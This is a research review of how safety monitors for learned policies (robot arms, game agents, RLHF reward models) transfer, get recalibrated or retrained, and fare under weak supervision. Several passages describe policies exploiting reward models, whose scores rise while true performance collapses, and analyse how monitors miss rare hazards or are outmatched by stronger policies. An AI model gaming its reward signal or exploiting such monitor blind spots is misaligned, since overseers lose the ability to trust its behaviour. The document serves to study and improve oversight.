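| Agent the person watches | Seconds per observation | Observations per catastrophic one | Catastrophic examples needed | Total time |
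|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner at Pong | 0.8 | 166 | 120 | about 4 hours |
| Agent that is already careful | 0.8 | 100,000 | 120 | about 110 days |

Training a monitor takes more human time when the agent is safer, because the monitor needs just as many examples of danger and the person must watch more safe behaviour to collect them. If the agent attempts dangerous actions half as often, labelling takes twice as long. Penalties given during labelling can have the same effect. In Space Invaders, an agent penalised for shooting the left barrier stayed to the left of it for many episodes and never went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting the missing examples would have taken 70 hours, and avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

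The practical argument for reuse is that if a monitor trained on a reckless beginner can be applied to a careful expert, the developer needs four hours of human oversight instead of 110 days. This saving depends on the beginner making the same kinds of mistake as the expert, and in Road Runner it didn't. Beginners also seldom reach the places where some catastrophes happen. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, agents of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching them would take a year or more.

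They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, or calling the person only when the agent nears danger or an unfamiliar state. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports progress with selective requests for help. After 5,000 steps, its agent matched one trained under continuous monitoring, although a trained policy stood in for the human expert. For a safety monitor, selective requests add a risk, because the program that decides when to call the person must never miss a new hazard.

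### Inferring what experts avoid

Inverse constraint learning uses recordings of a safe expert and a known reward to find high-reward behaviour that the expert avoided, so no one has to label catastrophes.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two bridges. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal quickly, and the lower bridge is the shorter route. An expert takes the upper bridge because there is a lion on the lower one. The simulator contains no lion, so a policy trained there takes the lower bridge. By comparing the two routes, a learner can infer that something makes the lower bridge unacceptable, even if it never finds out what.

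The usual method repeats two steps. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe them as a game between a policy and a constraint. Let J(π, f) be the average total of f that policy π collects over an episode, r the known reward, c a cost on forbidden states, and π_E the expert's policy. For a single task, the steps are:

1. Find the policy π that maximises J(π, r) while keeping J(π, c) below a small limit.
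2. Find the cost c that maximises J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), so that it falls on the states the learned policy visits and the expert does not.

At first c is zero everywhere, and the policy takes the lower bridge. The second step puts a cost on that bridge, so the policy takes another route in the next round. If the expert also avoided that third route, the second step puts a cost on it too. The process stops when the policy behaves like the expert. With several tasks, the second step averages over all of them, which helps because an expert on one task leaves many harmless states unvisited.

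The inference is sound if the expert is optimal. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, prove that any alternative that would earn more than an optimal, rule-abiding expert must break a rule somewhere, or the expert would have chosen it. The assumption of optimality matters when the new policy is stronger. Suppose the warehouse operators never lifted two boxes at once because they couldn't do it reliably, while the policy in the simulator can. Lifting two boxes earns more, so the method may infer that it was banned. The monitor would then raise an alarm when the new policy lifts two boxes, even though this is an improvement.

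Even if an expert is optimal, recordings of its behaviour don't determine which constraint it was following, because a constraint that banned everything outside the recordings would explain them just as well. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that favours the smallest set of bans that can account for the expert's behaviour. Their experiments show that how well a learned constraint transfers depends a great deal on keeping this set small.

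### From an ant to a point robot

Anwar and colleagues first learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot called the Ant, which earns reward for moving away from its starting point. The Ant walks backwards more easily than forwards, so they forbade the region more than three units behind the start. An expert Ant stayed out of that region, and the learner had to infer the ban from the expert's behaviour.

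They then applied the learned constraint to two new agents, the same Ant with two legs disabled and the Point robot, which has a different body and earned reward for moving anticlockwise in a circle. Each agent learned its task from scratch while obeying the constraint. Over five training runs, both reached expert-level reward.

Two simpler methods for learning the constraint failed this test. One trained a classifier to separate expert behaviour from that of an unconstrained agent, and the other adapted a well-known imitation method. Agents under these constraints never entered the forbidden region, but they earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint and whose episodes ended when it broke it. The learned constraints banned so much that the agents couldn't do their task. A monitor built on them would have missed no violations but raised a great many false alarms. The adapted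 imitation method had done as well as the paper's own method on the original Ant, so good performance on the source agent did not predict the failure.

The experimental setup also made the successful transfer easier. For the Point robot, the researchers retrained the constraint using only the Ant's horizontal position, because the rest of the Ant's 113 measurements describe a body that the Point robot doesn't have. So a person decided which features the two robots had in common, and the rule was a boundary in space that applies to any body. The new agents also trained under the constraint and could adapt to it, whereas a monitor placed over a finished policy has to judge behaviour that was learned without the monitor's rule.

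### Transfer tests from 2025 and 2026

Later methods learn constraints more accurately, but still imperfectly, even for the original agent. Zhang and colleagues use a learned model of the robot's movements to generate hypothetical paths that would have earned more reward than the expert's, and treat these as probable violations. In four simulated mazes, they scored the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. The score averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the main earlier method, which also had recordings that might contain violations. If the two regions were the same size, a score of 0.707 would mean that the learned one covers about 83% of the true one. They did not test the learned constraints on new agents.

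Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, applied learned rules in new surroundings but kept the same agent. The rules concern order and timing, such as "avoid the blue area until you have reached the green one". In one task, a gripper learned to slide a peg into a shallow hole tilted by up to 10 degrees, then was tested on holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees. The researchers counted an episode as a violation if the agent broke the true rule at any point.

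Cho and colleagues tested five earlier methods in the new surroundings. These methods broke the true rules in more than 85.9% of episodes, except for one that had a modest violation rate on a wiping task but often got stuck at the start. Several of them evaluate each moment separately, so they cannot express a rule containing "until". *ILCL* had the lowest violation rate overall, but it still broke the rule in 63.3% of episodes on the peg task. Cho and colleagues partly blame the way they trained the new policies, which let an agent commit small violations in exchange for reward.

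To assess the quality of the rule separately from that of the training, they examined 1,000 episodes in which the agent fully obeyed a learned rule. For the peg task, 11.2% of these episodes still broke the true rule, and for the other three rules the figure ranged from 0% to 18.5%. These results bear more directly on monitoring, since a monitor using the learned peg rule would have passed all 1,000 episodes, including the 11.2% that broke the true rule. That percentage is not a miss rate, which would also require a count of the violations the rule caught.

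Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) ran the closest recent test of transfer between robots in *CrossSafe*. They trained a safety filter on four of five simulated two-armed robots and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each robot in turn. The filter scores every action a motion planner proposes and substitutes its own if it predicts a collision. The planner ignored an obstacle the researchers had placed in its path, so without the filter the robots often hit it. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision.

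| Robot | No filter | Filter trained on this robot and three others | Filter trained only on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| Average | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

On average, the filter kept a little over half of its benefit on robots it had not been trained on, but the Piper robot did slightly worse with the filter than without it. Each figure in the last column comes from a single trained filter, so the differences between robots may be partly due to chance. The collision rate also does not distinguish collisions where the filter gave no alarm from those where its evasive action failed.

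The test is indirect evidence about rules learned from people, because the filter learned from distances calculated by the simulator rather than from human judgement. The same planner also controlled every robot, so the test varied the robot's body but not the skill of its policy.

Variety in the training data seems to help. When Tabbara and colleagues trained filters on one robot, collisions on the other robots averaged 54.4%, compared with 49.8% for filters trained on four robots. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a similar finding that learned rewards can transfer to agents or surroundings that move differently if the demonstrations came from sufficiently varied agents or surroundings.

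Some roboticists now separate the danger rules they expect to transfer from those they do not. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) suggests that general rules, such as avoiding people or handling fragile objects with care, may carry over more readily than physical limits. It also calls for developers to state what they must recheck whenever the robot or its policy changes. The system in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lets robots share what it learns about perception and prediction but keeps a separate stopping distance and joint limits for each robot.

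Inverse constraint learning tends to mix what counts as failure with the expert's ability to avoid it. Qadri and colleagues show that the states it marks as forbidden include those from which the expert could no longer avoid failure. In the warehouse, the ban on hitting workers applies equally to the operators and the new policy, but the alarm has to go off sooner for an arm that needs twice the distance to stop.

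## The view that a monitor must be retrained on the policy it watches

Some researchers argue that a monitor's measured accuracy holds only for the policy it was measured on. They generalize from cases like the alarm that goes off in time for a slow arm but too late for a fast one. Suppose engineers measured a 1% error rate while operators ran the warehouse arm. On this view, they can infer little from that figure about the monitor's accuracy once a learned policy takes over. They have to let the new policy run, label what it does and retrain the monitor on those labels.

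The argument comes from imitation learning. A policy that copies an expert has the same problem as the monitor, because it trains on states the expert visits but must act in states it reaches itself.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let T be the number of steps in an episode and ε the share of the expert's states in which the imitator chooses a different action. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the average total cost of policy π. If π\* is the expert, then

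J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + εT²

The chance that the imitator departs from the expert at some point in the episode is at most εT. After a departure, it may reach unfamiliar states and err at every later step, which adds a loss of at most T. Multiplying the two gives εT².

Some tasks come close to this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a case in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the learner's own prediction, so one wrong item makes those that follow wrong until a second error cancels it. By their formula, a learner with a 1% error rate in training makes about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 items, where one might expect a single mistake.

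More expert data may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. It kept falling off no matter how many human laps they added to the training data, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator had no examples of being pressed against one and sometimes got stuck there.

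### Labelling the states the learner visits

Ross and colleagues' solution, dataset aggregation or DAgger, collects examples from the learner's own states:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and ask the expert what the right action would have been in each state it reached.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and return to step 2.

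With one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never after 15. With a competing method that gradually mixed learned policies into the expert's, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

The guarantee for DAgger replaces one factor of T with a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

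J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any policy of the chosen type could achieve on the states from all N rounds. The bound holds for at least one of the trained policies after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. It also requires an expert who can label any state the learner reaches and a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks generally lack.

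The size of u depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so a fall does little harm. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u is about as large as T and the bound returns to order εT².

### What carries over to a monitor

A passive monitor scores behaviour without intervening, so its mistakes don't affect the next state and can't compound. If it misjudges 2% of the states the overseen policy visits, it makes an average of two errors in 100 steps and 20 in 1,000. The εT² result therefore doesn't apply directly to a passive monitor's error rate.

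It does help explain why that rate may rise when the overseen policy is an imitator. Compounding errors lead the policy into states that the monitor's training recordings don't cover, so the monitor is least reliable when the policy is most likely to fail.

DAgger's remedy becomes simpler for a passive monitor. An imitator needs many rounds of labelling because each retrained version visits new states, but a passive monitor does not change which states a fixed policy visits, so one sufficiently large round is enough. The monitor's labels must record whether the behaviour was hazardous, whereas DAgger's labels record what the expert would have done.

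More rounds become necessary if the developer updates the policy, or if the monitor itself starts to influence behaviour.

### A robot monitor updated after every round

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, repeatedly retrained a monitor while a robot arm was at work. In the first round, a person watched the robot continuously and took over whenever something looked wrong. The monitor learned to treat the moments just before each takeover as failures, so the researchers could collect examples of failure without letting the robot fail.

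At each step from the second round on, the monitor simulated 200 possible ten-step futures. It called the person for help if the predicted states were far from the original demonstrations, or if its classifier predicted failure at five of the last ten steps. After every round, the researchers retrained both the policy and the monitor on all the data so far.

The table gives the share of episodes that succeeded with the person's help. ThriftyDAgger, an earlier system, also learns from human corrections in each round, but uses different measures of novelty and risk to decide when to ask for them.

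| Task | Liu and colleagues, round 2 | Liu and colleagues, round 3 | ThriftyDAgger, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 98.5% | 100.0% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 93.2% | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 83.5% | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (real) | 80.0% | 82.9% | 70.0% |

These results show that the whole system works, but they don't isolate the benefit of retraining the monitor. The policy improved between rounds too, and no experiment kept an old monitor in place for comparison. Each task also had only one human operator.

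In a separate test, Liu and colleagues measured how well the monitor agreed with a person who watched every step. They divided the number of time steps that both flagged by the number that either flagged. The score ranged from 0.205 to 0.317 across the four tasks, compared with 0.044 to 0.197 for ThriftyDAgger. If the monitor and the person flagged the same number of steps, even the best score means that just under half of the steps the monitor flagged were also flagged by the person.

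The procedure may also preserve the monitor's misses. After the first round, the person watches only when the monitor flags a problem, so a missed hazard leads to no takeover, and the states involved enter the next training set as ordinary operation. Retraining can correct needless alerts, because the person looks and does nothing, but it may also train the monitor to treat the hazards it missed as safe. Liu and colleagues report no miss rates, so the size of this effect is unknown. Having someone watch a random sample of unflagged episodes would catch some of these cases, though not many if hazards are rare.

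### When the monitor can stop the robot

A monitor that halts a warehouse robot arm during every fast swing changes what the arm does next, so recordings of the arm running without interruption may not show the states it will reach when monitored.

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) worked out how this affects calibration. They simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway, with a neural network estimating its position from camera images. They counted a fault whenever the estimate was wrong by more than 1.3 metres across the runway or 7 degrees in heading. A separate anomaly score rose when the images looked unlike the network's training data, and the monitor braked the aircraft when that score was high enough.

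To set the threshold, they took every calibration run that contained a fault and recorded the anomaly score at the first faulty moment. For a chosen rate δ, the monitor raises an alarm once the current score exceeds about a share δ of those recorded scores. The surgical robot's threshold came from successful runs and limited false alarms. This one comes from faults, so it limits misses and guarantees nothing about false alarms:

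miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV(F, F′)

Here n is the number of calibration runs with a fault. F is the distribution of the aircraft's true state, estimated state and anomaly score at the first fault during calibration, and F′ is the corresponding distribution in use. If δ is 5%, n is 39 and the distance between F and F′ is 0.3, the bound is 5% + 2.5% + 30% = 37.5%.

F depends partly on which controller was driving when the faults occurred. The monitored controller always stays able to stop safely, so it may drive differently from an ordinary one and encounter faults in different places. Sinha and colleagues therefore use the monitored controller in the calibration runs, while a supervisor who knows the aircraft's true position brakes at the first fault. They prove that if the weather follows the same distribution in calibration and in use, F and F′ are identical and the last term disappears.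 Since the supervisor's decisions don't depend on the anomaly score, developers can collect this data before they have a working monitor.

They calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900, with weather that could turn to rain or snow partway through. The miss rate per run stayed within the bound at every setting they tried. With the bound set at 5%, the monitor almost never stopped an aircraft in a run without a fault. At 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the aircraft the monitor stopped would otherwise have left it.

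The experiment confirms that the remedy works when the controller and the mix of weather stay the same. It did not measure how much worse the monitor would have performed with calibration data from another controller, so there is only a theoretical upper limit on that harm.

### When the policy trains on the monitor's scores

Developers can also use a monitor's scores as a reward, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers from an early version of the language model, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn higher scores. The early version is the reward model's source policy, and the language model in training is the overseen policy, which moves further from the source with every update.

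Training on the reward model's scores leads the policy to new behaviour and also favours whatever the reward model wrongly approves. Suppose the reward model judges 1,000 answers from the early model and makes five mistakes, giving its highest scores to five bad answers. Its error rate is 0.5%. A policy that learns to produce the highest-scoring answers will produce bad answers like those five, and the reward model's error rate on them could approach 100%. The warehouse policy never receives the monitor's scores, so it would find such errors only by accident.

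Researchers have known about the problem for years. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) reproduces a plot from an Atari experiment in which a new agent trained on a frozen reward model. The agent's reward-model score kept rising while its true game score collapsed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the same pattern in language models, using a large reward model in place of human judges.

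### Old labels with new weights

The obvious fix is to collect new comparisons from the current policy, but this takes time and money. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead reuses the old comparisons and gives more weight to those whose responses resemble what the current policy would write.

They argue that even unlimited comparisons of the early model's answers would not be enough, because a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. Training therefore finds the best compromise for the answers in its data, and the best compromise for the early model's answers is generally not the best for the later model's. A reward model that could represent the preferences exactly might, with enough data, judge both sets of answers correctly.

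For a prompt s with a preferred answer a_w and a rejected answer a_l, the weight is

w = [π_new(a_w | s) × π_new(a_l | s)] / [π_old(a_w | s) × π_old(a_l | s)]

If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the preferred answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of six. Mittal and Gupta's weights for robot thresholds follow the same principle, but they had to estimate the ratio. A language model gives an exact probability for any answer, which is never zero, so the ratio always exists.

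Ackermann and colleagues run ordinary RLHF and pause after the policy has generated 100,000 answers. They calculate the weights, retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, and continue training the policy with the new scores. RLHF normally penalises a policy for moving too far from the early model, where the reward model is most accurate. After each retraining, they measure this distance from the latest policy instead.

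In practice, the researchers had to weaken the weights until they had almost no effect. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so the ratios can be extremely large or small, and a few comparisons would dominate training. To prevent this, they capped the ratios and raised them to the power of 0.001. A comparison that has become 10³⁰ times less likely should have almost no influence, but its weight falls only to about 0.93, and no weight can rise above about 1.002. Their proof that the corrected reward model approaches the best one for the new policy applies to the full weights, not to these weakened ones.

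The policies still improved. The table shows how often a large reward model, used in place of human judges, rated a policy's answer above a reference answer.

| Language model and task | Standard RLHF | Three rounds with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
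| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three training runs, and the other rows come from one run each. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, is partly due to a poor result for standard RLHF, since a method without a separate reward model reached 64.8%. The increase in training time was modest, from 549 to 653 minutes for Pythia 1B.

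Much of the improvement came from the changed penalty. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard RLHF won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. Changing only the penalty and keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation of about 2 to 3 points between repeated runs of the same method. These win rates also measure the policy's answers, not the reward model's error rate before and after retraining. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the whole procedure reduces drift than that reweighting old labels makes a monitor accurate again.

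Collecting new labels addresses the problem more directly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines repeated rounds of new feedback in a simulated benchmark. The policies exploited the reward model less as the rounds went on, although each round helped less than the one before. Restarting each round from the original policy worked reliably but limited how far training could go. Policies that started from other points often failed to recover from early exploitation, even when the reward model had improved.

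### Labels that arrive after the risk

Retraining, like recalibrating, requires developers to run the new policy before they have a monitor they can trust. Leike and colleagues describe feedback on an agent's own behaviour as only reactive. During this interval, both robot studies used a better supervisor than the monitor. Liu and colleagues had a person watch throughout the first round, and Sinha and colleagues used a simulator that knew the true position. A company would have to pay for an equivalent supervisor after every change of policy.

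Rare hazards make the interval long. For Sinha and colleagues' monitor to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% without raising the alarm all the time, developers need at least 20 examples of faults. A 1% guarantee requires at least 100. Suppose the warehouse arm makes 500 lifts a day and one in 1,000 is hazardous. Collecting 20 hazardous lifts would take about 40 days, and collecting 100 would take about 200. As with the careful Pong agent, a safer policy would make both waits longer. A company that updates its policy every month would never finish calibrating. It could keep the examples from earlier versions, but then the bound would again include the distance between the two distributions.

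Developers have tried to manage without new labels. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trained a reward model on labelled examples from one setting and unlabelled examples from another. One part of the network learns to distinguish the two settings, while the rest learns to represent them so similarly that the first part can't. In the test most like a move to a stronger policy, the model learned from ratings of short argument fragments and then scored complete student essays. Its scores correlated at 0.577 with the essays' actual ratings, compared with 0.516 for a model trained on the fragments alone and 0.857 for one trained on rated essays. Adding unlabelled essays closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two models. Researchers have also tested inventing examples of the new policy's hazards in advance, using probes on language models.

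### Behaviour that people cannot label

Retraining also assumes that someone can tell whether the new behaviour is hazardous. An operator who would drop two boxes if they lifted both at once may stop the arm whenever it lifts two. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, each stop becomes an example of failure, and the retrained monitor will call for help at the next two-box lift. The stop also prevents anyone from seeing whether the arm would have held on, which is the evidence needed to correct the label. Sinha and colleagues could rerun their simulator to see which aircraft would have left the runway, but nobody can replay a real lift.

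Leike and colleagues expect that for many tasks people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it. But they also list cases where unaided people can't judge the outcome, such as machine code, a complex corporate network, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear only later. More labels on the new policy's outputs won't help if the people supplying them can't recognise its mistakes.

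The experiments that support retraining mostly avoided this difficulty by using labellers that knew more than the policy. The expert for the Mario game was a near-optimal planner with full access to the game's internal state, and the supervisor for the aircraft knew the aircraft's exact position. In their main experiments, Ackermann and colleagues replaced human judgement with a model of 8 billion parameters, which was larger than any of the policies it judged. None of these studies tested a monitor retrained on labels from people less capable than the policy.

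## The view that weak supervision can oversee a stronger policy

The more optimistic researchers think people can oversee a policy even when they could not do its job or reliably label its mistakes. They make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a capable monitor can learn to judge better than whoever labelled its training data. The second is that a monitor can be less capable than the policy it watches, because checking work is easier than doing it.

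The training claim and the checking claim could each be true without the other. In the warehouse, a developer relying on the training claim would take a large model that has already learned a lot about how arms and boxes move, and train it on the operators' imperfect labels. A developer relying on the checking claim could leave an operator in charge, since a person can see a box slip even if they could never lift two at once.

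### The share of the gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the training claim at OpenAI by letting a small language model play the part of the fallible human:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a much larger model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.

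They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (result − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60% and the strong ceiling is 80%, a larger model that scores 75% after training on the weak labels has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. A model that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

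Burns and colleagues hoped that a large model trained on weak labels would do more than copy them, because it learns many concepts before it is trained on a particular task. A model that can write complicated code, for instance, probably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The weak labels then only need to indicate which concept to use, and they can do that even if many of them are wrong.

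### The 2023 results

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards the larger model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

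On chess puzzles, recovery could exceed 40% when the supervisor was close in size to the model it supervised, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Training a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, helped.

The results were worst for reward models, which are the closest of the three to a monitor. Larger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, and the chain of models made no difference. First training the larger model on the conversation text, without the preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 points.

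The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the supervisor and student reward models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every example once. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited weak labels, plain training should teach the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, so it would perform no better than the supervisor. This complicates the advice to keep labelling the new policy's behaviour, because more labels from someone who makes consistent mistakes can make the monitor worse.

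Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But Burns and colleagues doubt this will hold for human supervisors, because models trained on human writing may become very good at predicting what people would say, including when people are wrong.

### Where recovery stands in 2026

Some recent methods close nearly the whole gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that learns which of the weak supervisor's labels to trust and discards the rest. Models trained this way matched, and sometimes beat, models trained on correct labels in tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. However, *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes partial recovery as typical.

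In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one's supervision. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

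The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the 97% partly reflects tuning to the test. Transfer to other tasks is better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened results on code.

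Wen and colleagues also tried one of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's preference between the two answers, and corrects the labels before training. It had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, but on Claude Sonnet 4 it improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The strong model's preferences were too slight to correct many labels, perhaps because the researchers tried only one simple way of eliciting them.

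A monitor moved to a new policy also has to handle unfamiliar cases. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on weak labels from one collection of human preferences, then tested them on other collections about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. With plain training, the models came within 1.01 percentage points of the strong ceiling on familiar data but fell 6.37 points short on unfamiliar data. Weak labels accounted for only 1.15 points of that shortfall. The other 5.22 remained even when the strong model learned from correct labels, so the change of data lowered performance more than the weak supervision did. The collections differed in their prompts, answers and annotators, and none of the tests involved a policy that had become stronger.

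The recovery measure is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. For one pair of Qwen models in Le and colleagues' results, the supervisor was already within about 0.08 points of the ceiling, so a gain of 0.82 points over the supervisor counted as roughly 1,000% recovered.

### How a recovered gap can hide missed hazards

If 10 of 10,000 episodes are hazardous, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. Suppose the weak supervisor catches five of the 10 and raises 495 false alarms, so it makes 500 errors and is 95% accurate. Suppose also that a strong model trained on correct labels makes no errors, which leaves a gap of 5 points. If the strong model trained on the weak labels never raises an alarm, it recovers 4.9 of those points, or 98% of the gap, but its miss rate is 100%, compared with 50% for the weak supervisor.

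The published experiments would not reveal a failure like this. Burns and colleagues roughly balanced the two classes in their language tasks, and a preference test involves choosing the better of two answers, so it has no rare class to miss.

A supervisor's mistakes are also likely to be consistent on rare hazards. A strong model can learn the correct pattern despite tired operators mislabeling ordinary lifts at random, but if the operators call every fast swing safe because they have never seen one go wrong, the model can learn that error as a simple rule. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a related problem, in which a minority of cases is under-represented in the supervisor's training data or the student's. When ordinary training fails, they retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about. This improved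 their results, but it might also reinforce the student's error when it confidently calls a hazard safe.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Many puzzles are hard to solve and easy to check, and the checking claim extends this to other kinds of work. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on difficult mathematics in *Hard2Verify*. They gave 80 recent olympiad problems to three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours judging the steps, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. They found 58% of the steps correct.

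Each model then checked its own solutions. For every problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps the model had got right with the share it judged accurately. The second share was higher in all but a few cases. They infer that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

The comparison favours checking less than it appears to. A checker that passes every step agrees with the mathematicians only on the steps that were right, so its checking rate equals the solving rate. To do better, a model only has to flag more wrong steps than right ones. The table uses each checker's results on all 1,860 steps to show how little that requires. The share of steps a checker judges correctly can be calculated from its two error rates and the mix of right and wrong steps.

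| Checker | Steps judged correctly | False alarm rate per step | Miss rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 5.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 11.9% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 83% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 2.5% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 1.8% | 85.9% |
| Passing every step | 58% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 judged more steps correctly than the three models had solved, yet it missed 86% of the errors. Weaker checkers passed almost everything, so they missed more errors but had low false alarm rates.

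The checkers' ranking also roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some solving ability. This limits their hopeful conclusion. When they compared solving with checking, each model checked itself, so no checker was weaker than the model it checked. Errors by stronger models tend to be harder to catch.

GPT-5 missed 21.3% of wrong steps but passed only 6.3% of the solutions that contained an error, because flagging any one step was enough to reject the whole solution. The same rule led it to reject 14.3% of the fully correct solutions.

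In tests by Pandit and colleagues, letting the open model gpt-oss-120B reason for longer raised its score as a checker from 61.5 to 74.6. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct steps passed, so it is low if either share is low. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements from a smaller version of the model brought no meaningful gain. A developer with money for extra checking would therefore do better to spend it on a few careful checks than on many hurried ones, provided there is some way to decide which cases need them.

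### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger checker

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues use two thresholds to make that decision in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026). A weak checker gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The system rejects answers below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a stronger checker that uses more resources and makes the final decision. For a monitor, accepting a wrong answer is a miss and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm.

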